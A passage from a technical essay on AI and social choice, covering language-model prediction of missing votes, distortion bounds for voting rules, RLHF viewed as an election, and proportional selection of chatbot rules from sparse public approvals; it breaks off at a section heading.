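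Language models can guess a person's missing votes from a description of that person. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from 267 Brazilians who had compared pairs of proposals from the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. He trained language models on half the participants and tested them on the other half, describing each person only by demographic details and political leaning. The best model predicted 77% of the choices correctly, and several others about 70%. The models were usually more accurate than assuming that everyone prefers their own side's proposals. They date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well be more accurate.

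All six language models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for people without one. Some models also changed their prediction in more than 30% of cases when the order of the two proposals was reversed.

Even so, the predictions improved estimates for the whole group when there was little real data. The proposals' win rates among a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding predicted choices for another 20% of participants raised this to about 75%. When the sample was 25% of participants, the gain was only seven to ten percentage points.

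More complicated ballots are harder to predict. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) found that language models matched 84.5% of people's choices in US national elections. In a vote in the Swiss city of Aarau on which of many projects to fund from a public budget, their agreement with individual ballots averaged under 6%. A small conventional classifier did slightly better than the models.

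Yet the winning projects agreed much more closely, at about 70%, under rules that give groups of voters influence in proportion to their size. One of these, the method of equal shares, divides the budget equally among voters and funds a project when its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Adding predicted ballots for people likely to abstain also restored some projects that would have lost without their votes. Part of this success is due to the rule, since equal shares kept 84% of the winning projects even when 80% of voters abstained and nobody predicted their ballots.

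### Accurate votes and wrong totals

These results suggest that predicting individuals accurately is different from predicting the group accurately. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) argues that predictions can be wrong for most individuals and still add up to a good election forecast, provided the errors don't all lean towards the same party.

A model that predicts individual votes more accurately can still estimate total support less accurately. Suppose 80% of people in every group support a statement. A model that predicts each person's most likely vote is right for 80% of people, but it reports unanimous support. A model that instead predicts support for a randomly chosen 80% of people gets the total right, although it is correct for only 68% of individuals.

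In *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026) looked for such distortions in 14 real consultations. They hid some of the votes and predicted them with several methods, from simple matching of similar voters to neural networks. They also tested a small language model on three of the consultations. A method's accuracy on the hidden votes explained only about 5% of the variation in how well it preserved the statements' approval rates. In every consultation, every method gave more than 5% of the statements an approval rate outside the 95% confidence interval calculated from the real votes.

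The distortions were larger for particular groups. For each statement, Lequeu and colleagues identified the demographic group whose approval rate the predictions changed the most. Averaged over statements, that change was at least 21.7 percentage points for every method. An error of that size could make a divisive policy appear to have consensus support. More votes from each participant improved accuracy and reduced the distortion within groups, but did little to reduce it in the overall approval rates.

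The test of overall approval rates treats the people who voted on a statement as a random sample of all participants. If they aren't, a method that correctly adjusts for the difference could fail the test. The comparison within groups avoids this problem by using hidden votes, but it provides no evidence about people who never voted.

Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, tested what happens when answers are missing for different reasons. They deleted half the answers to each of 140 questions from US opinion surveys, filled them in again, and estimated how strongly each opinion was related to political ideology. They compared language models with multiple imputation, a standard statistical method that fills each gap several times to show how uncertain the result is. The table gives the share of cases in which a method's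 95% confidence interval contained the true figure:

| Method | Missing completely at random | Missing depending on ideology | Missing depending on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple imputation | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| Language model shown 100 similar respondents | 91% | 88% | 88% |
| Language model shown no respondents | 76% | 65% | 78% |

The language model in the table is gpt-oss-120b, the best of the six that Holtdirk and colleagues tested. All six were open-weight, so a stronger proprietary model might do better. The reliability of gpt-oss-120b varied by topic, falling to 76% on the worst survey, while that of multiple imputation never fell below 86%. Methods that ranked well on accuracy often ranked poorly on this test, especially when the chance that an answer was missing depended on the answer itself.

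Modelling why votes are missing can help predict them. *Computational Efficient and Minimax Optimal Nonignorable Matrix Completion* (2025) did this for US senators' votes on 1,648 bills and reduced errors by about 2% to 7% compared with the best alternative. This is a modest gain, and it comes from a setting where each senator has a long voting record.

### Should predicted votes count?

The best argument for counting predicted votes is that a company counting only the replies is in effect predicting that everyone else would have voted the same way. If young users rarely reply and a model predicts their views reasonably well, its predictions should be more accurate than that assumption. The Brazilian results suggest that predicted votes help most when there are very few real answers.

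If a company has 1,000 replies and uses a model to predict another 9,000 votes, it still has only 1,000 people's answers, plus whatever the model learned elsewhere. Treating the total as a sample of 10,000 makes the result look far more certain than it is. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply, because the predictions come from one model and share its mistakes. If the model overstates support for policy A by five points, adding more predictions won't reduce that error.

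Other objections would remain even if the predictions were more accurate. Some people abstain deliberately, and Majumdar and colleagues say that voting on their behalf may be neither relevant nor desired. People can't correct a predicted vote they don't know about. Whoever trains the model could shift thousands of votes at once, which is easier to hide than persuading thousands of people. Lequeu and colleagues conclude that predictions can complement a consultation that already has broad participation, but can't replace it.

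Using real answers to correct the predictions is safer. Holtdirk and colleagues mention a technique for doing this, called prediction-powered inference. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of all users approve of a policy. The company then asks a random sample of users, for whom the model predicted 72% approval, and finds that only 64% approve. It subtracts the eight-point difference from 70% and reports 62%. If the sample is random and everyone in it replies, the model's errors cancel on average, whatever their cause. But the bias returns if some people in the sample don't reply for reasons connected with their views.

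The savings depend on how accurate the model's predictions are. Suppose that 60% of users approve and that the model's errors are balanced between the two sides. In this simple form of the technique, predictions that are right 75% of the time don't reduce the number of real answers the company needs, because the corrections vary as much from person to person as the votes themselves. At 90% accuracy, the company needs fewer than half as many real answers as it would without predictions.

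For ranked ballots, the company can treat predictions as probabilities instead of votes. It repeatedly fills in the missing preferences by drawing from those probabilities and reports how often each policy wins. It should then run the exercise again with the silent users' predicted preferences shifted a few percentage points in each direction. If the winner changes, the company needs more real answers from those users before it decides.

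## Welfare guarantees from a few bits per person, and AI training data

If a group with little data adopted a voting rule only as a way to satisfy people overall, it can look for an option whose total utility is close to the highest available instead of finding the rule's winner. Utility is a number for how much a voter values an option. Unlike a ranking, it captures the strength of a preference.

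### Distortion

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of what can go wrong. Half the voters prefer a to b, the other half prefer b to a, and the organisers pick a. Suppose a's supporters value both options at about 1/2, while b's supporters value b at 1 and a at 0. The average utility is then about 1/4 for a and 3/4 for b, so picking a gives the group about a third of the utility it would have had from b.

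Distortion is the worst case of this ratio:

distortion = max of (total utility of the best option) / (total utility of the chosen option)

The maximum covers every electorate and every set of utilities that fits the voters' answers. A distortion of 1 is perfect. Researchers usually assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1, so that no voter gains influence by having larger utilities overall.

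With n voters and m options, plurality has a distortion of at most m² if each voter's values for the options sum to 1. At least n/m voters rank the winner first, and each of them values it at 1/m or more, so its total value is at least n/m². No option's total can exceed n. With ten options, plurality therefore guarantees only 1% of the best total. No deterministic rule that uses only rankings can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

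Borda's distortion is infinite. Suppose half the voters rank four options A, B, C, D and the other half rank them D, B, C, A. B wins with an average of 2 points per voter, against 1.5 for A and D. But if all the voters care only about their favourites, B's total utility is zero, because nobody ranks it first.

Plurality does better than Borda on this measure, which seems odd. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, consider such results a major drawback of the approach, since few social choice theorists would recommend plurality. The problem arises because rankings don't show how strong preferences are, so the worst case can involve almost any strength. Choosing the winner by a weighted lottery reduces the distortion to about √m, but asking people a different question is a better remedy.

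### How much welfare a bit can buy

In *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues look for the questions that guarantee the most welfare for a given number of bits per voter. Every voter gets the same question, which can be about utilities as well as rankings.

With one extra bit from each voter, the distortion grows like m√m instead of m², where m is the number of options. Besides naming a favourite, each voter says whether it accounts for more than 1/√m of their total utility, which is a tenth when there are 100 options.

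In the general version of this method, voters name their top t options and place each one in a range of utilities. Suppose there are 1,000 options and voters place all of them, using 11 ranges. The lowest range goes from zero to one millionth, and the top of each later range is about four times the top of the one before. The organisers treat every utility as the top of its range, so they overestimate it by a factor of at most four, except for the tiny utilities in the lowest range. The option with the highest estimated total therefore has at least a quarter of the best possible total. Each voter sends about 3,460 bits, compared with 8,500 for a full ranking, which guarantees a far smaller share of the best possible total.

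Ignoring logarithmic factors, Mandal and colleagues' method achieves a distortion of order d with about m/d bits per voter, but they proved only that at least m/d² bits are necessary. *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, by Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, later closed this gap by proving that a fixed question needs at least order m/d bits. If the organisers can choose the question at random before putting it to everyone, about m/d³ bits are enough, and no method can achieve the same distortion with fewer.

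The proof for fixed questions uses a puzzle. About d players each hold m/d of the options, and they must determine whether their sets are all separate or whether some option belongs to a sizeable share of them. The players need at least m bits between them, or about m/d each. A voting rule with low distortion would solve the puzzle. If each player spreads their utility evenly over the options they hold, a widely shared option has total utility on the order of d times that of any unshared option, so the rule would have to find it.

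In the randomised method, each voter condenses their utilities into a few weighted sums, using random weights that the organisers publish. Adding these sums across voters gives the same weighted sums of the options' total utilities. From these, the organisers can draw an option with probability proportional to the square of its total utility. They make about 4m/d³ draws and choose the drawn option with the highest estimated total. Squaring gives the best option a good enough chance of being drawn if its total is much higher than the others', and otherwise the drawn options are likely to be good enough.

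At realistic sizes, the logarithmic factors can change which method needs fewer bits. With 1,000 options and a distortion of 10, the full formulas, without their constants, give about 990 bits for the randomised method and 660 for the fixed question, even though m/d³ is only 1 and m/d is 100. The randomised method needs fewer bits only if the group accepts a distortion above about 12. It also requires voters to know their utility for every option before they can calculate any sum.

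Voters can send far less information if they can be asked different questions. Suppose the organisers pick a voter at random, draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1, and ask whether they value a given policy above that number. A voter who values the policy at 0.3 says yes with probability 0.3, so the share of yes answers estimates the policy's average utility. Each person sends one bit, and a random sample of people is enough. Mandal and colleagues mention methods of this kind but argue that a common ballot is the normal practice in voting. This is a fair point about elections, but it matters less for a company surveying its users, which can easily show different people different questions. The harder problem is that people may not be able to place a policy on a scale from 0 to 1 at all.

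### When voters and options share a space

In *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, Kempe (2019) thinks that software agents might be able to compute such utilities but doubts that people choosing between political candidates can. He therefore uses only rankings, and instead assumes that voters and options are points in a common space and that voters prefer nearer options. The aim is to keep the total distance from voters to the chosen option small. Distortion is that total divided by the smallest possible total.

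This assumption greatly improves the guarantees. Anshelevich and colleagues report that Copeland has a distortion of 5, and that a newer rule achieves 3, the best possible for a deterministic rule with full rankings. But the assumption is strong. Gölz and colleagues point out that it implies that if one person likes both x and y, another person who likes x must also like y reasonably well. This fails when two users both want a blunt assistant, but one wants it to be funny and the other wants it to be serious.

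Even in a common space, a deterministic rule does badly with short ballots. Suppose nine of ten policies are nearly identical and the tenth, A, is very different. A tenth of the users are halfway between A and the other nine, at distance 1 from each, and name A as their favourite. The rest are right next to the nine and split their first places evenly among them. Every policy then has 10% of the first places, so plurality may elect A. The average distance to A is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9, compared with 0.1 for any other policy, so the distortion is 19.

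Kempe proves that if voters reveal only which options are in k positions of their rankings of m options, every deterministic rule has a distortion of at least (2m−k)/k. With ten options and only favourites revealed, this lower bound is 19. A generalisation of Copeland gets within a constant factor of the bound using top-k ballots. If voters can send any b bits about their rankings in a single round, the lower bound is (2m−4)/b − 1, which is about 199 for 1,000 options and ten bits per voter.

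Random choice removes most of the problem. If the organisers pick a user at random and adopt that user's favourite, A wins in the example only one time in ten. The expected distance is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.28, so the distortion is 2.8. Kempe gives a rule of this type that guarantees a distortion of at most 3 − 2/m using only first choices. He also observes that most organisations are reluctant to make important decisions at random. This objection may be weaker when a group is deciding how often a language model should give each kind of answer, because the model already samples its outputs at random.

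### RLHF as an election

The comparisons that developers collect for RLHF are even sparser than these ballots. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, note that the datasets typically don't record who made which comparison. In such data, one person who made 50 comparisons looks the same as 50 people who made one each.

The developer uses the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each output x a number r(x). Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted chance that a person prefers x to y is

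1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

The developer then trains the AI model to produce outputs with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

This formula describes a single judge who sometimes makes mistakes. When people really disagree, fitting it amounts to holding an election. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues shows that if the data are unlimited and every output can have its own reward, the rewards rank the outputs by Borda score, which is, apart from scaling, an output's average win rate against the comparison pool. At the best fit, each output's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so an output with a higher actual win rate must have a higher reward.

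Suppose 60% of users rank three outputs A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and the developer compares all pairs equally often. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other outputs. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, an average of 70%. The fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. They imply that people prefer B to A 58% of the time, although the true figure is 40%.

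This result depends on how common C is in the comparison pool, even though nobody ranks C first. If A and B are equally common, B gets a higher reward than A only when C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. Language models often word the same answer in many ways, so the number of paraphrases of C can determine whether A or B gets the higher reward. The survey describes a correction by Procaccia and co-authors that gives less weight to outputs that are similar to many others. To use it, the developer has to decide how to measure the distance between outputs.

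Some developers replace the answers about each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the rewards. According to the survey, this turns the rule into Copeland, so A would win here.

Reward models used in practice score every output with one set of parameters, and this can violate even the weakest requirements. The survey reports a proof that a reward model linear in the outputs' features can rank one output above another even when everyone prefers the second. The parameters that best fit the other comparisons may get this one wrong.

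### How much welfare RLHF can lose

Gölz and colleagues show that noise in people's answers makes Borda's infinite distortion less of a problem for RLHF. Someone who is nearly indifferent between two outputs chooses almost at random, while someone with a strong preference nearly always picks the same one. Win rates therefore contain some information about how strong people's preferences are.

In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each output, and prefers x to y with probability

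1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

The parameter β measures how reliably people choose what they value more. If a user picks a worthless output over a perfect one 1% of the time, β is ln 99, or about 4.60. When each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

once the number of outputs is large. For β = 4.60, this is 2.34.

An example comes close to this limit. About 19% of users value policy A at 1 and every other policy at 0. The other 81% value A at 0 and every other policy at 0.1. When A is compared with another policy, the first group chooses A 99% of the time and the second group 39% of the time, so A wins about half of its comparisons. Nobody has a preference among the other policies, so those pairs also split evenly. The comparison results are therefore the same for every policy, although A's average utility is 0.19 and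 the others' is 0.08.

This happens because the link between utility and choice is curved. Raising a policy's utility advantage from 0 to 0.1 adds 11 percentage points to its chance of being chosen, but raising it from 0 to 1 adds only 49, so weak preferences get too much weight. If the link were a straight line, as with the random threshold question, the win rates would identify the policy with the highest average utility.

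More comparisons per person can help, but only if the method uses the fact that the same person made them. Suppose that a person's choices vary independently around fixed utilities. In the example, 31% of people would choose A in both of two comparisons, while only 25% would twice choose any other particular policy over ones they value equally. This sets A apart, but the figure would also be 31% if the 19% hated A instead, valuing it at 0 and everything else at 1, while the 81% mildly preferred it. A third comparison distinguishes these cases, since 23% choose A all three times in the first and 19% in the second.

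Standard methods don't use these patterns. Gölz and colleagues prove that, however many comparisons each person makes, the 2.34 limit still applies to any method whose chance of choosing an option that loses every majority contest is at most 1 in m. These methods include Borda and Nash learning from human feedback, which achieves the limit.

Nash learning looks for a lottery over outputs without using rewards. On average, people prefer the chosen lottery's output to that of any other lottery at least half the time. If there is a Condorcet winner, such as A in the 60–40 example, the lottery always picks it. If majorities form a cycle, the lottery spreads its probability over several outputs. Social choice theorists call this rule maximal lotteries.

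The proof of its guarantee is short. For β = 4.60, straight-line bounds on the curve show that x's win rate against y exceeds one half by at most

1.149 × (average utility of x) − 0.49 × (average utility of y)

Let x be the Nash lottery and y the best possible choice. The lottery wins at least half the time, so this expression can't be negative. The best choice therefore has at most 1.149/0.49 = 2.34 times the lottery's average utility.

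| Method | Distortion for β = 4.60, with no limit on changes to the model | When the model must stay close to its original behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF | Above 2.34, at most 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any limit for some ways of choosing pairs |

A version of their construction shows why RLHF can do so badly in the last column. Let 4% of users value output B at 1 and both A and C at 0. The other 96% value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0. A's average utility is 0.21 and B's is 0.04, and people prefer A to B 70% of the time. But B beats C in 4.9% of their comparisons, while A beats C in only 4.6%. If 99% of the outputs in the comparison pool are C, the comparisons with C outweigh those between A and B, and B gets the higher reward. This is harmless if the model can learn to produce C. But if the original model almost never produces C and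 can't change much, training steers it from A to B.

In this example, the comparison pool differs greatly from what the model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. They say the same issue affects Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' comparisons. Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, and for some ways of choosing pairs, the top-ranked model's average utility could be an arbitrarily small fraction of another model's.

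### One comparison finds the average

Ge and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion by assuming more about people's preferences. They represent each output as a list of D numbers, called its embedding, and each person as a list of D numbers for how much they care about each feature and in which direction. A person's utility for an output is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. Each person's list can be drawn as an arrow of length 1, and they prefer x to y if the direction from y's embedding to x's is less than 90 degrees from their arrow.

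The result also requires that the organisers can find a pair of outputs that differ in any direction they choose. For each person, they pick a direction at random, show the person a pair that differs in that direction, and record the direction only if the person prefers the first output. They then average over everyone, counting unrecorded directions as zero.

When people with the same arrow answer many random questions, the recorded directions all lie in the half of the space around that arrow. They are spread symmetrically around it, so their sideways parts cancel and their average points along the arrow. The average's length is a known constant that depends only on D (1/π for two dimensions), and dividing by it gives the arrow itself. In a mixed population, the same calculation gives the average of everyone's arrows, and multiplying that average by an output's embedding gives the output's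 average utility. One comparison per person is therefore enough to find the output with the highest average utility.

The number of people required is of order D/ε², where D is the number of dimensions and ε is the permitted error. With 1,000 dimensions and an error of 0.1, that is 100,000 people, ignoring constant factors.

### Two comparisons find the spread

Average utility can hide severe disagreement. In the survey's example, one response gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the rest 1. Both have the same average, but a group that dislikes inequality would choose the first.

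One comparison per person isn't always enough to distinguish such cases. Suppose half the users want long answers, half want short ones, and nobody cares about anything else. In a second population, half want jokes, half don't, and nobody cares about length. Every question splits both populations evenly, because each user has a counterpart with opposite preferences who gives the opposite answer. Yet a very long answer without jokes divides the first population and leaves the second indifferent.

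Asking each person two questions distinguishes the populations. If both questions are mainly about length, people in the first population answer them consistently, while answers in the second depend on any small differences in humour between the outputs.

The calculation extends the one for the average. For each person, the organisers draw two random directions and multiply every component of the first by every component of the second. They keep the products only if the person prefers the first output in both pairs. They then average these products over everyone and divide by the square of the known constant, which gives the average of every product of two features in people's arrows. These averages determine the variance of any output's utility. A group can then score outputs by, say, average utility minus half the standard deviation. In the survey's example, the first response scores 2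 and the second 1.5.

Such scores are harder to estimate precisely than averages. Under Ge and colleagues' bounds, halving the error for a score that includes the standard deviation takes 16 times as many people, rather than the usual four times.

One might expect that learning the average products of three or four features would take three or four questions per person. Ge and colleagues prove that two are enough to determine the entire distribution of preferences. The proof has two steps:

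1. Answers to single questions show how many arrows lie in each half of the space. Anything that is the same for an arrow and its opposite cancels out, but everything that changes sign between them can be recovered. This includes the average of every product of an odd number of features.
2. A product of an even number of features can be split into two odd products. One question provides information about each, and because the same person answers both, the organisers can estimate the average of the two multiplied together.

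Together, these averages determine the distribution, but the number of people required may be enormous. For products of four features in D dimensions, the upper bound on this number grows like D² if each person answers four questions and like (D+1)¹⁴ if each answers two. With ten dimensions, (D+1)¹⁴ is about 380 trillion. Better methods may need far fewer people than these bounds, but for now the result shows only what is possible in principle.

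The organisers can replace the two comparisons with a single graded question that asks whether the person prefers x to y by more than a fixed amount. For almost every choice of that amount, the answers determine the whole distribution, because opposite arrows no longer give exactly opposite answers.

### Why earlier results were more pessimistic

Single comparisons identify the best average for Ge and colleagues but not for Gölz and colleagues because the two settings differ in which questions the organisers can ask. Noise doesn't explain the difference, since the results of Ge and colleagues also hold for Bradley–Terry answers.

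The example where 19% of users love policy A fits the linear model if there are 101 policies and each is a separate feature. The keen supporters' arrows have length 1, and so do everyone else's, because 100 utilities of 0.1 give a length of √(100 × 0.01) = 1. Comparisons between two policies still can't identify A. But the organisers may also be able to ask people to choose between a neutral output and a bundle with a tenth of each of the other 100 policies. About 90% of people would choose the bundle, compared with 92% if a different policy were the special one. This difference resolves the ambiguity, provided that such a bundle exists and people can judge it.

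The same distinction explains earlier negative results for linear utilities. Ge and colleagues recall that even full rankings can't guarantee a constant share of the best total utility, but those results concern a fixed electorate and a fixed set of comparisons. A ranking of ten given outputs shows which side of certain boundaries a person is on, but not how far from them. Asking about new pairs that differ in other directions can narrow down that distance, and with a large population, the organisers can ask each person about just one pair.

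The assumption that every arrow has length 1 also matters because it gives everyone the same overall strength of preference. A user who hardly cares how the assistant behaves counts as much as one who depends on it every day. Noiseless comparisons can't test this assumption, however many are collected, because multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten leaves their answers unchanged.

### What training data contain

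Typical RLHF data don't meet the conditions for the two-comparison result:

| What the result requires | What developers usually have |
|---|---|
| A record of which answers came from the same person | Often no record of who answered |
| Random comparisons in every direction of the embedding space | Outputs that a model generated, often many versions of a few answers |
| Utilities that are linear in a known embedding | An embedding that may change while the developer trains the reward model |
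| People drawn at random from the population | A small group of evaluators |

Only the first row concerns spread alone. The other three also affect the average, so existing datasets may not identify the best average even though one comparison per person is enough in theory. The survey describes the linear model as a convenient special case. Its argument is based on how developers collect data, and it doesn't measure how far any particular dataset falls short.

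The first gap is the easiest to fix. According to the survey, developers often ask people to rank several outputs and then split each ranking into pairs. The original ranking links several comparisons by one person, so the developer only has to keep the ranking intact or store the same random code with each of its pairs. The survey also cites work by Cherapanamjeri and co-authors showing that, under suitable conditions, asking people to pick the best of three outputs can reveal essentially everything about the distribution of preferences.

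The second gap is harder to close, because the developer would have to deliberately generate pairs of outputs to cover directions the model rarely explores. Ge and colleagues leave open what organisers can learn when they can ask about only some directions.

Many preference datasets already record whether a preference is strong or weak, which resembles the graded question and doesn't require any link between answers. But the method requires "strong" to mean the same utility difference for everyone, and people may use the word differently. Ge and colleagues also have no estimate of how many graded answers are enough, because the method can't recover certain features of the distribution at some thresholds, and near those thresholds it magnifies small sampling errors.

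## Choosing a representative set from sparse approvals

An AI assistant follows many rules, so a developer that consults the public usually has to choose a set of k statements out of m. The set should represent everyone, although each person has judged only a few statements. People typically approve or disapprove of the statements they judge without ranking them. Social choice theorists treat this as a committee election, because choosing k statements from approvals is mathematically the same as electing k committee members.

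Participants on Polis vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) describes a Polis discussion of ride-sharing rules in Taiwan. Participants submitted 197 statements, and the average participant voted on fewer than 11 of them, about 5%.

### How Anthropic's public constitution came about

In 2023 the AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to ask US adults what rules a chatbot should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 people contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic then used the resulting rules to train a model with Constitutional AI, a method in which a grader model picks whichever of two responses better fits a written principle.

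If everyone had voted on everything, there would have been about 1.13 million votes, so participants cast 3.4% of the possible total. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules that training could not implement, which left 275 statements. Even if every vote concerned one of those 275, participants cast only 13.9% of the possible votes on them. The average person voted 38 times. (The published average of 34 votes per person seems to be the average per statement, since 38,252 divided by 1,127 is 33.9.)

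The team chose the rules as follows:

1. Polis sorted participants into opinion groups according to how they voted. It found two.
2. For each statement, the team estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. The product is called group-aware consensus.
3. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723.
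4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. The final document, which Anthropic (2023) published, has 75 principles.

A statement passes if just over 85% of each group agrees with it. It fails if everyone in one group agrees but only 70% of the other does, even if that other group is small. Each group therefore has close to a veto, but neither can be sure of passing a rule that only it supports. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* lists two statements that failed because the groups didn't agree on them. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare.

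Sparse voting also makes the cut-off imprecise. The 275 statements received at most 139 votes each on average, or about 70 from each group if the groups were equal in size. Even if those voters were a random sample of each group, a score near the cut-off would have a margin of error of about 0.10. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were probably close enough to the cut-off for chance to decide whether they passed.

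### Public input since then

No developer appears to have chosen a set of rules by public vote in 2025 or 2026. The nearest equivalent is OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports more than 1,000 participants from over 50 countries. According to OpenAI, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts. OpenAI used the results to draft proposals for the Model Spec.

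For each prompt, participants also rated six criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. But OpenAI didn't show the added criteria to anyone else, so each has only its author's rating. That makes it impossible to tell whether only the author or a third of the participants would support an added criterion.

Anthropic (2026) published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, but it was an opinion poll about their hopes and fears for AI. The company's current rules are in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes itself as a statement of Anthropic's intentions. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it is investing in further ways to collect public feedback.

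### When a minority deserves a seat

Suppose 100 users together choose five rules. Sixty approve only A1 to A5, and the other 40 approve only B1 to B5. If the five rules with the most approvals win, the set is A1 to A5, and 40% of users get nothing they approve of. Polis's list of the most popular statements has the same weakness.

With five seats for 100 people, 20 people who agree on a rule can reasonably claim one seat. In general, n/k voters can claim one seat and ℓn/k voters can claim ℓ. Researchers have turned this idea into several conditions:

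- **Justified representation (JR).** Whenever at least n/k voters all approve some statement, at least one of them approves a chosen statement.
- **Extended justified representation (EJR).** Whenever at least ℓn/k voters all approve the same ℓ statements, at least one of them approves ℓ or more chosen statements.
- **EJR+.** The same holds even if the ℓn/k voters agree on only one statement, provided that it isn't in the chosen set.
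- **PJR+.** For the groups covered by EJR+, the chosen set contains ℓ statements that each have some supporter in the group. Different members may support different ones.

In the example, the set containing A1 to A4 and B1 satisfies JR. EJR requires two of the B rules, because the 40 users are entitled to two seats and agree on more than two rules. It also requires three of the A rules, so the set must have three A rules and two B rules.

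The condition requires only one satisfied member per group, but it applies to every group that is large enough. If we set that member aside and at least ℓn/k members remain, one of them must also be satisfied. Repeating this shows that fewer than ℓn/k members can get less than the group's entitlement.

A set can satisfy all these conditions without containing anything distinctive. If all 100 users also approve five uncontroversial rules, choosing those five gives everyone five approved rules, and neither camp has a further claim. Anthropic's public constitution is probably an example. With 95 ideas and 1,002 people, a group of 11 is large enough to claim a seat under JR. But at least 72% of each opinion group agreed with every statement that passed, so it is very unlikely that 11 people rejected them all. The selection almost certainly satisfies JR, but it leaves out the main disagreement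 between the two groups. Organisers who want the set to reflect disagreements could set aside the statements that nearly everyone accepts and choose among the rest.

### Why fixed questions fail

Halpern and colleagues study a platform that shows each person at most t statements. They first simplify the organisers' task by assuming that each question reveals how the entire population votes on those t statements, including which statements the same people approve. Even then, organisers who fix all their questions in advance may need an impractical number to guarantee justified representation (JR).

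A variation on one of their examples shows why. There are 1,000 statements and two seats. Half the users approve only statement X, the other half all approve the same 19 other statements, and nobody approves the remaining 980. X must have a seat, because half the users approve nothing else. But X and the 19 others each have 50% approval, so organisers can't tell them apart until they ask a question that includes at least two of them. If they never do, they have to pick two of the 20 at random, which gives X a seat 10% of the time.

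The number of questions needed here grows with the number of pairs of statements, which is of order m². For larger sets, asking about pairs isn't enough. Halpern and colleagues construct a case with six seats and seven equally popular statements, where every pair has the same overlap. Only questions that include three of the seven can identify the one that must be chosen, so the number of questions is of order m³. A computer search found similar cases that require on the order of m¹¹ questions for some larger k, so doubling the number of statements multiplies the number of questions by about 2,000.

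A platform that chooses its questions as it goes can avoid this. In the example with X, the platform can tentatively select one of the 19 statements and show it to newcomers alongside each of the others. X then stands out as the only popular statement whose supporters reject the tentative choice.

### Showing newcomers the promising statements

The adaptive algorithm is based on proportional approval voting (PAV). Under PAV, a voter gives a set one point for the first statement in it that they approve, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. The set's score is the average over all voters. An approval therefore adds most to the score when it comes from a voter who approves little else in the set.

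The algorithm starts with any k statements and then repeats these steps:

1. Show newcomers the current set, together with some of the other statements, until every statement outside the set has enough votes.
2. Calculate how much each outside statement would add to the PAV score.
3. If the largest gain is at least 1/k, add that statement and drop the one whose removal costs the least. Otherwise stop.

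In the example with 60 A supporters and 40 B supporters, suppose the algorithm starts with A1 to A5. Adding B1 would gain 0.40, because 40% of users approve it and approve nothing else in the set. This is above 1/5, so B1 replaces one of the As. Adding B2 would then gain 0.40 × 1/2 = 0.20, which just meets the threshold, so B2 replaces another A. After that, a third B would gain 0.13 and a fourth A 0.15. Both are below 1/5, so the algorithm stops with three As and two Bs.

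The stopping rule guarantees EJR. Suppose ℓn/k voters agree on ℓ statements, but each of them approves fewer than ℓ of the chosen ones. Then at least one statement they all approve is outside the set. Adding it would gain at least 1/ℓ from each of these voters, who make up a share ℓ/k of the population, so the average gain would be at least 1/k and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm must stop eventually, because with exact answers each swap raises the score by at least 1/k² and the score can't exceed 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k.

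When each answer comes from one randomly chosen person, the algorithm has to estimate the gains from samples. Halpern and colleagues prove that it still achieves EJR with high probability, using on the order of mk⁶ log k log m people. This grows almost linearly in m, but the constants are very large. For five statements out of 275, with 20 shown to each person and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about six billion people. If a group must be twice as large to make the same claim, the figure falls to about 18 million.

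The algorithm also needs t, the number of votes each person casts, to be larger than k, the size of the set, because everyone votes on the whole current set. It could pick five or ten statements to summarise a discussion, but not Anthropic's 75 principles, because people voted only 38 times each.

### Tests on Polis and Reddit

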